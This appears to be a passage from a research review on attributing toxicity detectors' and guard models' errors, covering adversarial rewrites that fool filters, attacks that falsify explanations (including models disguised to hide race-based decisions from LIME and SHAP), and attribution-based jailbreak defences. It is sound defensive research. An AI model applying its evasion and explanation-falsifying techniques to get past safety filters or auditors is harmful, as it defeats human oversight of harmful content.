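Editing a text can show that a change in wording changes the output, but not which parts of the network are responsible. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for those parts in toxicity classifiers. They used an automated search to alter texts so that a classifier gave the wrong answer while the meaning stayed much the same. They then switched off the classifier's attention heads one at a time. These components pass information between positions in a text. If switching off a head restores the right answer, the error probably depended on that head.

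Very few attention heads accounted for much of the error. Switching off one head in RoBERTa raised accuracy on the altered texts by 70.4 percentage points for Wikipedia comments and 29.8 points for machine-written statements about minority groups.

The cost depended on how many of the ordinary texts were toxic. On a natural mix of Wikipedia comments, of which 7.9% were toxic, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points, but on balanced sets it fell by 5 to 12 points. With two heads switched off in RoBERTa, the loss on Wikipedia comments grew steadily with the share of toxic ones:

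| Share of toxic comments | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost (points) | 1.7 | 10.9 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 36.9 |

These figures imply that the altered classifier missed about 41 percentage points more of the toxic comments and made about 3 points fewer errors on harmless ones. Most comments in a natural mix are harmless, so overall accuracy hides this loss. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the heads that cause the errors also detect toxicity, so switching them off is a poor fix for a detector meant to catch rare abuse.

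The two functions were easier to separate in Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. On the machine-written statements, the ten heads that mattered most for ordinary texts did not overlap with the ten most involved in the errors. Switching off one head raised accuracy on altered texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that several guard models rely on refusal-like wording as a shortcut when they judge whether a response is harmful.

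### The checking model as a harm proxy

The editing method gets all its information about harm from the original label and the checking model. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted CivilComments edits and found that 49 had kept the correct label. One failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. Even at that rate, failures could account for at most 11 points of an average drop, since no edit can lower a probability by more than 100 points. Outright labelling mistakes therefore cannot explain drops of 43 to 52 points across the patterns as a whole. But the reviewer saw only five edits for each pattern and judged whether the label had changed, not whether the comment had become milder.

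Agreement with human labels is also an incomplete test of a judge model. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judge models pairs of responses that differed only in a superficial feature unrelated to safety. The right answer was always a tie, yet one judge preferred the same version almost every time. Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily more resistant to such features.

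Those judges are now old, but newer ones have a related problem. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) that six judges inconsistently rated paraphrases of the same advice in regulated fields such as finance, but were more reliable on overt harm such as violence. Checking an edit requires a judge to give the same verdict on two wordings of the same content, so the method is probably better suited to open abuse than to subtly dangerous advice.

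A checking model can make two kinds of mistake. If it shares a shortcut with the detector, it may classify text as harmless whenever the pattern is missing, and so reject the edits that remove the pattern. That leaves too few edits to test the pattern, and the shortcut goes unnoticed. If the checking model misses a real harm, it accepts edits that remove that harm, which makes a harm-causing feature look detector-only. The second mistake is more dangerous because a developer might then train the detector to ignore the feature.

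Harm that depends on context makes the second mistake more likely. If a forum's members use an innocent-looking phrase as a threat, the checking model needs that context. Giving it a description of the forum's customs might not be enough, because Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 LLM judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety departed from their prior assumptions.

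Finding harm that the detector misses requires the opposite edit, one that removes the harm and leaves everything else unchanged. If the detector's score barely moves, the detector was not responding to the harm. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and machine edits meant to reverse the label of sexist or hateful texts. The machine edits often changed too little to reverse the label, and the paper recommended that people check the labels. Current language models are surely better editors, but a person may still need to decide borderline cases.

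### Patterns that never reach the test

The method can only test patterns that GPT-4o proposes and can express as a program. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes shortcuts that depend on topic, style or meaning. Planting a shortcut would test GPT-4o's proposals only for shortcuts of the kind planted.

The filters let only ten of the 223 distinct patterns in CivilComments reach the editing stage, and the classifiers may well use some of the others. The filters also require a pattern to be associated with the label in the training data. Wording devised to fool a detector may never have appeared in that data, so this method could miss it even if it changes the verdict every time.

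Candidates can also come from inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active on any one text. Another language model then describes each feature from examples of the texts that activate it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses such features to find cues that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. This method doesn't rely on a model's suggestions, and it may find patterns that are hard to write as a program. But the descriptions can be wrong, and someone would still have to edit each feature out of real texts and check whether the harm changed.

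## People using saliency to mislead an injury filter

Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model edit texts and another check that the label was still correct. Contractors for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did a similar job by hand. They rewrote passages of fiction so that a filter no longer detected an injury that was still there. They used an attribution method to help choose which words to change. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which aimed to find the filter's failures and train the filter on them.

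### The filter and the editing tool

The filter reads three sentences of a story and a fourth that continues it, and estimates the probability that the fourth introduces an injury. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut counts as an injury, including illness and death. Ziegler and colleagues chose a simple task so that people without special training could recognize a failure. The filter was a language model with 304 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

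Each contractor edited a passage until the filter's score fell below a threshold, while trying to keep an injury in the text. The editing tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradient norms, the measure that did best on BERT in the planted-shortcut tests. It also suggested replacement words, ranked by how much each would lower the score.

In a small experiment, Ziegler and colleagues measured the average time a contractor needed to find one failure, with and without the tool. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

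| Filter | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on failures | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After training on failures | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cut the time needed by about 35% on the first filter and 41% on the second. The intervals don't overlap in either row, so the saving is probably real, but its size is uncertain for the second filter. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without the tool.

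### Whether the injury was still there

A low score shows only that $D$ has fallen, so Ziegler and colleagues checked $H$ separately in their main evaluation. Two other contractors labelled each tool-assisted rewrite, and a third settled disagreements. The labellers did not know where a passage came from. They found an injury in 84% of the 1,584 rewrites. In the other 16%, the edits satisfied the filter but, in the labellers' view, also removed the injury.

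The figure of 84% is probably too high. Because of a miscommunication, the labellers could not answer "Unsure", and Ziegler and colleagues say that many borderline passages got a "Yes" as a result. The share was 62% among the rewrites collected earlier for training, when "Unsure" was an option, though the two sets also differ in other ways. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the edited passages, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones.

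Most of the contractors' rewrites also implied an injury instead of describing one, so many of the edits lowered $H$ as well as $D$. A yes-or-no label does not show this drop in $H$. The contractors had no reason to avoid it, since their task was to get a low score while keeping some injury in the text. But one of the researchers, using the same tool, took about an hour to produce a passage that the filter classified as injury-free even though a character unambiguously dies in it. This shows that the filter did not fail only on borderline cases.

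### What the gradient contributed

The highlights came from the filter's gradient, so they showed where the filter was sensitive. The contractors had to judge for themselves whether a change would remove the injury.

The invented three-feature detector shows why this judgement was necessary. Its gradient norms rank the harmful content first and the alarm word second. Someone who trusted the ranking would change the content first, and the attempt would fail because the text would become harmless. Changing the alarm word would lower the score almost as much without reducing the harm, but the ranking doesn't show this difference.

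At most, then, the study shows that an attribution of $D$ saves time for people who can already tell harm-causing features from detector-only ones. Even this is uncertain, because the contractors got the highlights and the suggestions together, and the suggestions could account for all the time saved. Ranking the suggestions is an intervention, not an attribution, because it requires only the filter's score for each altered text.

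The ranked suggestions may account for much of the tools' benefit, because they show the effect of a whole new word directly, while a gradient may predict it badly. But the highlights may have helped people decide where to look for suggestions. An experiment could settle this by giving some contractors only the highlights and others only the suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues leave the relative value of the tools to future work.

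### When changing a word removes the hate

Unlike the contractors, an automated search can't notice when an edit removes the injury. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied hate speech detectors using texts that six language models had written about 34 identity groups. For three of the detectors, they scored each word's influence with a version of leave-one-out that replaces the word with a placeholder. The most influential words were often the names of identity groups.

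The researchers then ran automated edits on hateful texts, and the detectors missed most of the edited versions. Three of the researchers read 450 edited texts and judged whether each was still hateful towards the same group. Only 35% to 44% of texts were still hateful after edits that rephrased the whole text. For the four other kinds of edit, the share was between 71.4% and 100%, depending on the edit and the detector. Texts stopped being hateful mainly because the edit had changed too many of the words for the identity group.

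Shen and colleagues repeated one kind of edit but kept those words unchanged. The share of texts that remained hateful rose from 73–93% to 95–100%. Each percentage comes from at most 30 texts, and a single text could account for the smallest of the three increases. The detectors still missed at least 85% of the edited texts, so changing other words was usually enough to alter the verdict.

In Joshi and colleagues' terms, a group's name in hate speech has high necessity and low sufficiency, because changing the name can make the text no longer hateful, but adding it to a neutral sentence does not make that sentence hateful. The heavy weight that the detectors gave these words was therefore partly justified.

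The two targets should overlap somewhat in any detector that works reasonably well, since it must rely on much of what makes a text harmful. The overlap may well be largest near the top of the ranking. If so, a developer who treated the highest-scoring words as shortcuts and trained the detector to ignore them would remove some of its best evidence. The words that Shen and colleagues' second experiment did change were lower-risk choices, in the sense that changing them rarely removed the hate.

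The results also depend on how a feature is changed. Deleting an insult may remove the harm, but replacing it with an equally hurtful expression may change only the detector's score. An attribution gives the insult one number, which doesn't separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of its wording.

### Editing without trying to deceive

People can also mislead a detector unintentionally. *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) introduced an editing tool for people whose comments a toxicity classifier had flagged. Like Redwood's tool, it highlighted influential words and suggested alternatives, but it was meant to help people write less toxic comments. Fifty people each edited four comments in an ordinary text editor and then four with the tool.

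The classifier still flagged 9.9% of the comments edited without the tool and 2.4% of those edited with it. Another 1,458 people then rated the edited comments without knowing which had been edited with the tool. On average, they found the comments edited with the tool more toxic than the others. Both kinds of edit kept the original meaning about 60% of the time, so the difference does not seem to come from one group making more drastic changes.

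The tool showed people a live toxicity score, and they apparently worked on lowering the score instead of making the text less toxic. Everyone used the ordinary editor first, so tiredness may have made the later edits worse, but it would not explain why the classifier gave them lower toxicity scores.

Wright and colleagues based the highlights on the classifier's attention, which took 99 milliseconds to compute, compared with 1,880 for Integrated Gradients. Both methods agreed about equally well with the words that the researchers had marked as toxic in 50 texts. This comparison tests how plausible the highlights look to people, so they may not show which words the classifier relied on. As in the Redwood study, the effect of the highlights can't be separated from that of the suggestions.

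### Training on the failures

Redwood's contractors looked for failures so that the researchers could add them to the filter's training data, a procedure called adversarial training. A passage that still describes an injury after an edit has lowered its score is a useful training example, because it teaches the filter to recognize the injury despite the changed wording. But if the edit removed the injury and the passage is still labeled as injurious, the filter learns to flag harmless text.

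Ziegler and colleagues added failures in three rounds. The first consisted of 1,492 passages written without the tool, the second of 12,514 paraphrases by the language model GPT-3, and the third of 4,904 tool-assisted rewrites. Each round also included passages that the labellers considered harmless.

After all three rounds, finding a failure took twice as long as before with the tool and 2.2 times as long without it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). On ordinary passages, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, both before and after the extra training. This many false alarms was acceptable because the filter only had to choose among several continuations of a story, and readers liked the ones it accepted about as much as unfiltered ones.

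This is a real improvement, but it is unclear how much of it came from saliency. Only the third round used saliency, and the contractors in that round also had the suggestions. The test used the same kind of editing as the training, so the filter may have partly learned to recognize edited text. If so, it could remain just as vulnerable to other kinds of changes.

The training data was also limited because it came mostly from contractors who wrote borderline injuries. Ziegler and colleagues point out that the failures people find depend greatly on who is looking, and that their own researchers used different strategies and found more severe failures. Passages that misled the final filter also worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that the remaining failures were old weaknesses the training had missed rather than new ones it had created.

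*Cutting the Fuse* (2025) proposes a more direct use of explanations in software that detects intruders on a computer network. The method starts with known malicious activity that the detector misclassifies as benign, and uses an explanation to find the surrounding activity responsible for the error. A security analyst checks the result. The detector then trains on two versions of the malicious activity, one with the misleading context and one without.

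Here the harm is known before anyone computes an attribution, so people only need the attribution to find what is hiding the harm from the detector. An analyst is still needed, because the attribution may highlight ambiguous activity that did not cause the error. *Cutting the Fuse* presents the procedure as preliminary.

### Whether published explanations help attackers

An attacker can learn from a faithful attribution what the detector responds to, just as a developer can. *Survey on Explainability-Weaponising Adversarial Attack Vectors against Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews research from 2020 to 2025 and reports that explanations can make attacks more effective and more efficient. Most of the studies it covers are about evasion, where the attacker changes an input to get the wrong verdict, rather than about falsifying the attribution itself.

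Withholding explanations gives only partial protection. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations to extract private information, notes that some attackers can work out the explanation from the model's predictions. This also works for evasion, since Shen and colleagues found the influential words using only the detectors' scores.

An attacker is easier to detect without a published explanation to work from. Most of the automated edits in HateBench took more than 100 queries per text, largely to find which words mattered. Shen and colleagues suggest that platforms watch for long runs of nearly identical queries. A published attribution could make many of those queries unnecessary, making the attack harder to detect.

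Less detailed disclosures may help attackers less. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied what attackers gain from knowing only whether an image classifier has been hardened against attack. This knowledge reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

Refusing to explain anything also has a drawback, because people whose posts a detector removes have a reasonable interest in knowing why. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes explanations that are true but deliberately narrow. Suppose a lender rejects everyone with an income below $5,000. It could tell a rejected 19-year-old that it rejects people aged 20 or younger with an income below $5,000. This is correct, but it does not reveal that the rule applies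 at every age.

Zhong and colleagues designed the method to stop competitors from copying a model, and it requires a model made of explicit rules. A guard model has no such rules to narrow down, so a platform that wanted to explain its verdicts this way would need a different kind of detector.

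## Attributions that can be falsified

Redwood's contractors used accurate attributions to find a filter's weak points. An attacker can also interfere with the attribution so that it highlights the wrong features. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews over 50 papers on such attacks and the defences against them. Some attacks change an input slightly to alter its attribution without altering the prediction. Anyone who sends messages to a detector could attempt this. Other attacks change the model so that its explanations look innocent, which requires control of the model.

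### Small changes to an image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly and changed each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. They searched for changes that would alter the attribution maps as much as possible without changing the predicted class. The new images looked the same as the originals and the classifier's confidence hardly changed, but the maps were very different. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the maps from three methods shifted to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

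Random noise of the same size as the attacker's perturbation was enough to cause part of the change. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose what the new attribution map looks like. They altered photographs so that each one's map resembled that of an unrelated picture. In one example, a photograph of a dog produced the map of a cat, and in another, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They ran 100 trials for each of six methods, including plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The predicted class never changed, and the vector of class probabilities typically moved by only about 0.001.

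Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are broken. A gradient correctly describes the network's slope at the original image and at the altered one, and the two slopes differ. The problem is that people read the map as showing which parts of the picture matter, and those parts should not change when the picture looks the same.

### Why the gradient can jump

Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together. The output varies continuously across a join, but the slope is constant within each piece and jumps from one piece to the next. Take an invented detector with a single input $x$, whose output is $0.4+0.5x$ up to $x=1$ and stays at 0.9 beyond that:

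| Input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.895 | 0.5 |
| 1.01 | 0.900 | 0 |

Raising the input by 0.02 moves the output by only 0.005, but the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0. The feature now looks irrelevant, even though the output would drop to 0.4 without it.

With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients avoids the problem in this example, scoring 0.495 before the change and 0.5 after it. With several features, however, completeness fixes only the total. Suppose a detector returns the larger of two numbers, the strength of the harmful content and the strength of the alarming wording. A text has content 1.01 and wording 1.00, and a slight edit turns these into 1.00 and 1.01. The output is 1.01 both times:

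| Method | Content and wording before | Content and wording after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.01, 0 | 0, 1.01 |
| Shapley values | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01 |

Integrated Gradients moves all the credit from one feature to the other, because the straight line from zero now runs through a different linear piece. Shapley values and leave-one-out barely change, because they are sums and differences of a few outputs, none of which changed much.

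Large inputs make this kind of attack easier, because thousands of tiny changes can add up to a big change in slope. Ghorbani and colleagues found that small images were harder to attack than large ones.

### Small changes to a text

Any change to a word is visible, so attacks on text replace words with similar ones. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) attacked six kinds of classifier this way, including BERT and RoBERTa, on five datasets of news and reviews. Their replacements kept the predicted class and changed the attributions much more than random synonyms did, for every classifier and attribution method they tested. In one news story, the correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients scores was −0.07, while the classifier's confidence went from 0.99 to 0.97.

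One of the attacked methods sums the absolute values of each word's gradient. This is very close to the gradient norm, which found almost every planted token in BERT when tested on ordinary comments. That result is little evidence of how well the norm works on comments written to mislead it.

But the edits did not always preserve the meaning. In the news story, one edit replaced a politician's name with another politician's. Ivankay and colleagues checked similarity with an automatic measure, which can miss a change like this. An attribution can reasonably change when the meaning does, so some of the drop in correlation may be legitimate. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) reports even lower correlations from edits that stay closer to the original meaning, again according to an automatic measure. So the fragility is probably real, but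 its size is uncertain.

An attacker may not need access to the detector. Edits that Ivankay and colleagues designed for one classifier and attribution method also disturbed the attributions of others, though less strongly.

### Models that look innocent

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered inputs, many of which look nothing like real data. A dishonest developer can therefore falsify the attributions by building a model that treats altered inputs differently from real ones. Hsia and colleagues used the same trick to inflate deletion scores.

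Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested the idea with models that decided by race or gender alone. The datasets covered 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often the disguise moved race or gender out of first place in the explanation, and how often the disguised model still made the same prediction as the openly biased one:

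| Dataset | Hidden from LIME | Same prediction | Hidden from SHAP | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's score for race went from −0.42 to 0, even though race still determined the prediction. SHAP was harder to deceive than the table suggests. On the communities data, the disguise always worked but changed a quarter of the predictions, so the model no longer discriminated in exactly the same way. Models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP.

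Gradients have a different weakness. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. A model's gradients can therefore come mostly from a term that hardly affects its predictions.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, altered a BERT classifier of film reviews so that its gradients pointed to the first word of each sentence. Its predictions stayed the same 99% of the time. The share of sentences in which the first word ranked highest changed as follows:

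| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Integrated Gradients was less affected because it adds up gradients along a path, where the rises and falls of a ripple largely cancel. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original part of the model to have small gradients, the figure for Integrated Gradients rose to 47.8%.

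A theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why accurate predictions do not prevent such manipulation. Real data fill only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. A model's outputs on that surface determine its slopes along the surface but do not constrain its slopes in directions that leave it. The invented detectors $D_1$ and $D_2$ are a simple case, since they agree on every training text but have different attributions.

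The sanity checks would probably not expose a model like the altered BERT classifier, since randomizing its weights would destroy the misleading gradients too.

Explanations that look for changes to the input have a related problem. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues studied methods that search for a small change that would earn someone a better outcome. One method found that two groups needed changes of almost the same size, 35.7 and 35.3. After a small hidden adjustment to the favoured group's data, the second figure fell to 1.8. The manipulation exploits the way these searches follow the model's output step by step. Edits like those in Ravuru and Srivastava's method should be safer, because a separate language model writes them without using the detector.

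### Smoothing and other defences

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed smoothing the joins between a network's linear pieces. They replace each sharp corner with a curve, whose sharpness depends on a number $\beta$. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $p_0$ are nearby inputs with the same output, then under mild conditions

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

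Here $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along which the output stays constant, $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply the surface of constant output bends, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. A smaller $\beta$ therefore puts a tighter limit on how much an attacker can change the gradient map.

In the one-feature example, smoothing the corner with $\beta=1$ gives gradients of 0.251 at $x=0.99$ and 0.249 at $x=1.01$, instead of 0.5 and 0. This defence removes the jump, but the attribution now describes a smoother network, so neither gradient is the slope of the detector in use.

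On manipulated photographs, smoothing recovered the original maps for all six methods. An attacker who knew about the smoothing was still much less successful than against ordinary maps. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. Although SmoothGrad resists altered images, Wang and colleagues found that it failed almost completely against an altered model.

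Statistical testing is another option. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, add random noise to an input many times, compute an attribution for each copy and estimate each feature's median score. They then average only the scores inside a confidence interval around the median, which removes extreme values. They tried this on 100 photographs that an attacker had altered to produce a chosen map, and measured the average difference per pixel between the resulting map and the attacker's choice:

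| Attribution method | No defence | Defence | Defence known to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP, which passes the output score back through the layers | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK, which searches for a small decisive region | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

The defence moved every map away from the attacker's choice, though only slightly for MASK. But a map of pure noise would also differ from the attacker's choice, so these results do not show that the defence recovered the correct map. Gan and colleagues also applied the defence to a toxicity classifier, where it made attributions more stable when words were replaced with random synonyms. Such replacements are much easier to withstand than a deliberate attack.

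Averaging several attribution methods can also help. Baniecki and Biecek give an example in which an attacker manipulated guided backpropagation, but the average of three other methods was more resistant. An attacker who expected averaging could presumably target the average instead. Developers can also train the network to have stable attributions. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) did this for handwritten digits and reports much more robust gradient maps with little effect on accuracy.

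The best defence against models built to deceive may be to test them on realistic inputs. The disguise in Slack and colleagues' first study depended on recognizing altered data. LIME kept ranking race as the most important feature until the model could recognize altered data with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.8. Natural rewrites of a text should be harder to recognize than texts with missing words. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to protect LIME and SHAP.

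### What a hostile message could hide

Comparing $H$ and $D$ requires an accurate attribution of $D$. In the example with two strengths, the edited text is almost exactly as harmful as before and gets the same score, but Integrated Gradients now assigns the harmful content an attribution of 0. A developer would conclude that the detector misses the content and reacts only to the alarming wording. Removing the wording and running the detector again would reveal the mistake, because the score would stay at 1.00.

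An attacker might also want to manipulate the verdict and the attribution together. Gan and colleagues describe an existing attack on image classifiers that changes the predicted class while keeping the attribution map close to that of the original image. If a similar attack works on text, a harmful message could pass the detector with an attribution that looks normal to a reviewer.

The attribution of $H$ could also be falsified if the harm proxy is a judge model, since the same techniques could apply to it. Human labels avoid this, although a misleading text can still deceive the labeler.

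Most of the evidence comes from image networks and older text classifiers, so it is unclear how far this applies to current guard models. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have falsified a guard model's attributions.

The nearest recent experiment is in *AttnTrace* (2025), which uses a language model's attention weights to find which text in its context caused an answer. The paper tests its method against malicious texts designed to produce a wrong answer while receiving little attention. It makes the attack easier by using the attention from only one layer, but still finds it difficult to push the weights low enough to escape detection. This is mildly encouraging, but these texts had to both influence the answer and avoid attention, whereas an attacker who only wants to confuse an attribution can leave the model's output unchanged.

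## Attributing a language model's compliance to its prompt

Someone investigating a harmful prompt can compute attributions on the language model that answers it instead of on a detector. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model answers such a request anyway. Attributing the model's behaviour seems closer to attributing $H$, because the harm of a prompt is the harm in the reply. A whole reply is awkward to use as an attribution target, so most methods use a simpler one, such as whether the model begins by agreeing or refusing.

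### Token Highlighter

Successful jailbreaks often make a model open its reply with an offer to help. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, fix one such opening sentence, $y$, and score each token in the prompt by how strongly its embedding affects the log-probability of that sentence:

$$\text{influence}(x_i)=\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x)\rVert$$

This is the gradient norm with a new target. The defence selects the most influential quarter of the tokens and multiplies their embeddings by 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the model, before the model generates its reply. Hu and colleagues scale the embeddings down rather than delete the tokens because earlier work found that deletion made answers to ordinary questions considerably worse.

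Hu and colleagues tested the defence on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 100 harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. They report that it blocks a variety of attacks and that the models still answer ordinary questions competently. But they also found that damping a larger share of the tokens lowers both the success of attacks and the quality of ordinary answers.

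A norm has no sign, which matters here because damping a token can push the model either way. Multiplying an embedding by $\beta$ changes the log-probability by roughly

$$-(1-\beta)\,x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x)$$

This change is gradient times input, multiplied by a negative constant. The norm limits the size of the change but doesn't determine its sign. A token that makes the model refuse can therefore have a high influence score, and damping it would make the model more compliant. The dangerous word in a request is a likely example. Damping that word may lead the model to answer a vaguer, less dangerous question, so the defence could still succeed without finding the jailbreak.

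### Compliance and harm

The probability of a compliant opening is one of the common harm proxies, but compliance is only half of what makes a reply harmful. The request also has to be for something dangerous. Suppose a model complies with every harmless request, with 10% of plainly worded dangerous requests, and with 90% of dangerous requests that come with a jailbreak. Its reply causes harm of 1 if it complies with a dangerous request and 0 otherwise. For a prompt with both a dangerous request and a jailbreak, leave-one-out gives:

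| Part of the prompt | Attribution of compliance | Attribution of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail in the request | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Jailbreak wording | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without the dangerous detail, the model complies slightly more often, but its replies are harmless. The detail therefore has the largest score for harm and a negative score for compliance. The jailbreak wording scores 0.8 for both harm and compliance. Removing this wording makes the expected reply much less harmful, so it is a harm-causing feature even if it contains nothing offensive.

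An attribution of compliance can therefore help find a jailbreak in a prompt already known to be dangerous. It can't show whether a prompt is dangerous, because the same calculation would still highlight a quarter of the tokens in a request for a bread recipe.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses the same influence score to find false answers that an attacker has planted in the documents a model retrieves. This is further evidence that a high score is not specific to dangerous requests.

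A fixed compliant opening is also a narrow measure of compliance, because a model can agree in many ways. A prompt token could make the model more compliant without making that opening more likely. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports the average probabilities of a model's first word. On harmless requests, the most likely first word, "Here", had a probability of only 0.26, compared with 0.95 for "I" on harmful requests, since refusals tend to begin that way. Refusal is therefore easier to measure from the opening, at least in models that refuse in a standard way.

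### Attributing the whole reply

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, avoid relying on the opening. Their method, ConceptX, scores only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and treats each as a player in a Shapley-style calculation. For a set $S$ of words that remain in the prompt, the payoff is the similarity in meaning between the model's reply and a target text $t$:

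$$v(S)=\cos\bigl(\text{Emb}(f(S)),\,\text{Emb}(t)\bigr)$$

Here $f(S)$ is the reply, and Emb turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The target text can be the model's original reply or a word such as "harmful". With the original reply as the target, a prompt word scores highly if leaving it out changes the reply a lot.

Amara and colleagues tested this on 1,113 short jailbreak prompts for Mistral-7B. They removed the highest-scoring word from each prompt and had a judge model rate the new reply:

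| Word removed, or other defence | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Random token | 38.3% |
| Top token from TokenSHAP, an earlier Shapley method | 31.2% |
| Top word from ConceptX, with the original reply as target | 24.2% |
| Top word from ConceptX, with "harmful" as target | 31.5% |
| Word that GPT-4o mini considered responsible | 23.3% |
| No word removed, but a reminder to be safe added | 22.3% |

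Aiming the attribution at harm made it less useful. The ConceptX result with "harmful" as the target comes from a version that replaces missing words with neutral ones, and that version did better (28.1%) when the target was the original reply. One likely reason is that the calculation measures how close a reply's meaning is to the word "harmful". A refusal that explains why a request is harmful may be closer to that word than dangerous instructions that never mention harm.

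The comparison with random removal also somewhat favors ConceptX, because a random token may be "the" or "of", while ConceptX always removes a content word. Removing a random content word would have been a fairer control. The difference between ConceptX and GPT-4o mini is about ten prompts, so it is probably noise.

A safer reply also doesn't show whether ConceptX found a word that made the request harmful or one that helped the jailbreak work. Replacing the top word with its antonym, or with a random word if it had none, left 30.8% of attacks successful, while removing it left 24.2%. Amara and colleagues explain that harm usually depends on nouns, many of which have no antonym, and that removal disrupts the sentence more. So in many prompts, the method may have removed the subject of the dangerous request and left the jailbreak wording in place.

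### SHAP on a filter and on the answering model

In *Explain-Delete-Defend*, Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac (2025) tried SHAP on both a detector and an answering model. They wanted a faster alternative to erase-and-check, a defence that deletes many parts of a prompt in turn and rejects the prompt if a safety filter flags any shortened version.

Their attacks all came from one automated search, which appends up to 20 meaningless-looking tokens to a harmful request. The filter they tested was a small classifier. The researchers used SHAP to measure how much each token contributed to the filter's score for "safe", deleted the highest-scoring tokens once, and ran the filter again. If the appended tokens were hiding the harmful request from the filter, deleting them should expose it, so the experiment in effect looks for detector-only features.

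The filter caught at most about 75% of the attacks when the researchers deleted 55% of the tokens. When they deleted only 15% to 25%, it caught fewer than 40% of the attacks with eight or more appended tokens. It never caught much more than 30% when they ranked the tokens by single deletions instead of SHAP. Erase-and-check caught over 90% even when it tried only a random 30% of the possible deletions.

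The other experiment had no filter and tested for harm-causing features. The researchers computed SHAP scores on the answering model, Vicuna-7B, deleted the highest-scoring tokens and had the model reply to what was left. Deleting 5% of the tokens reduced harmful replies from 100% to 20%, and deleting 20% reduced them to about 5%.
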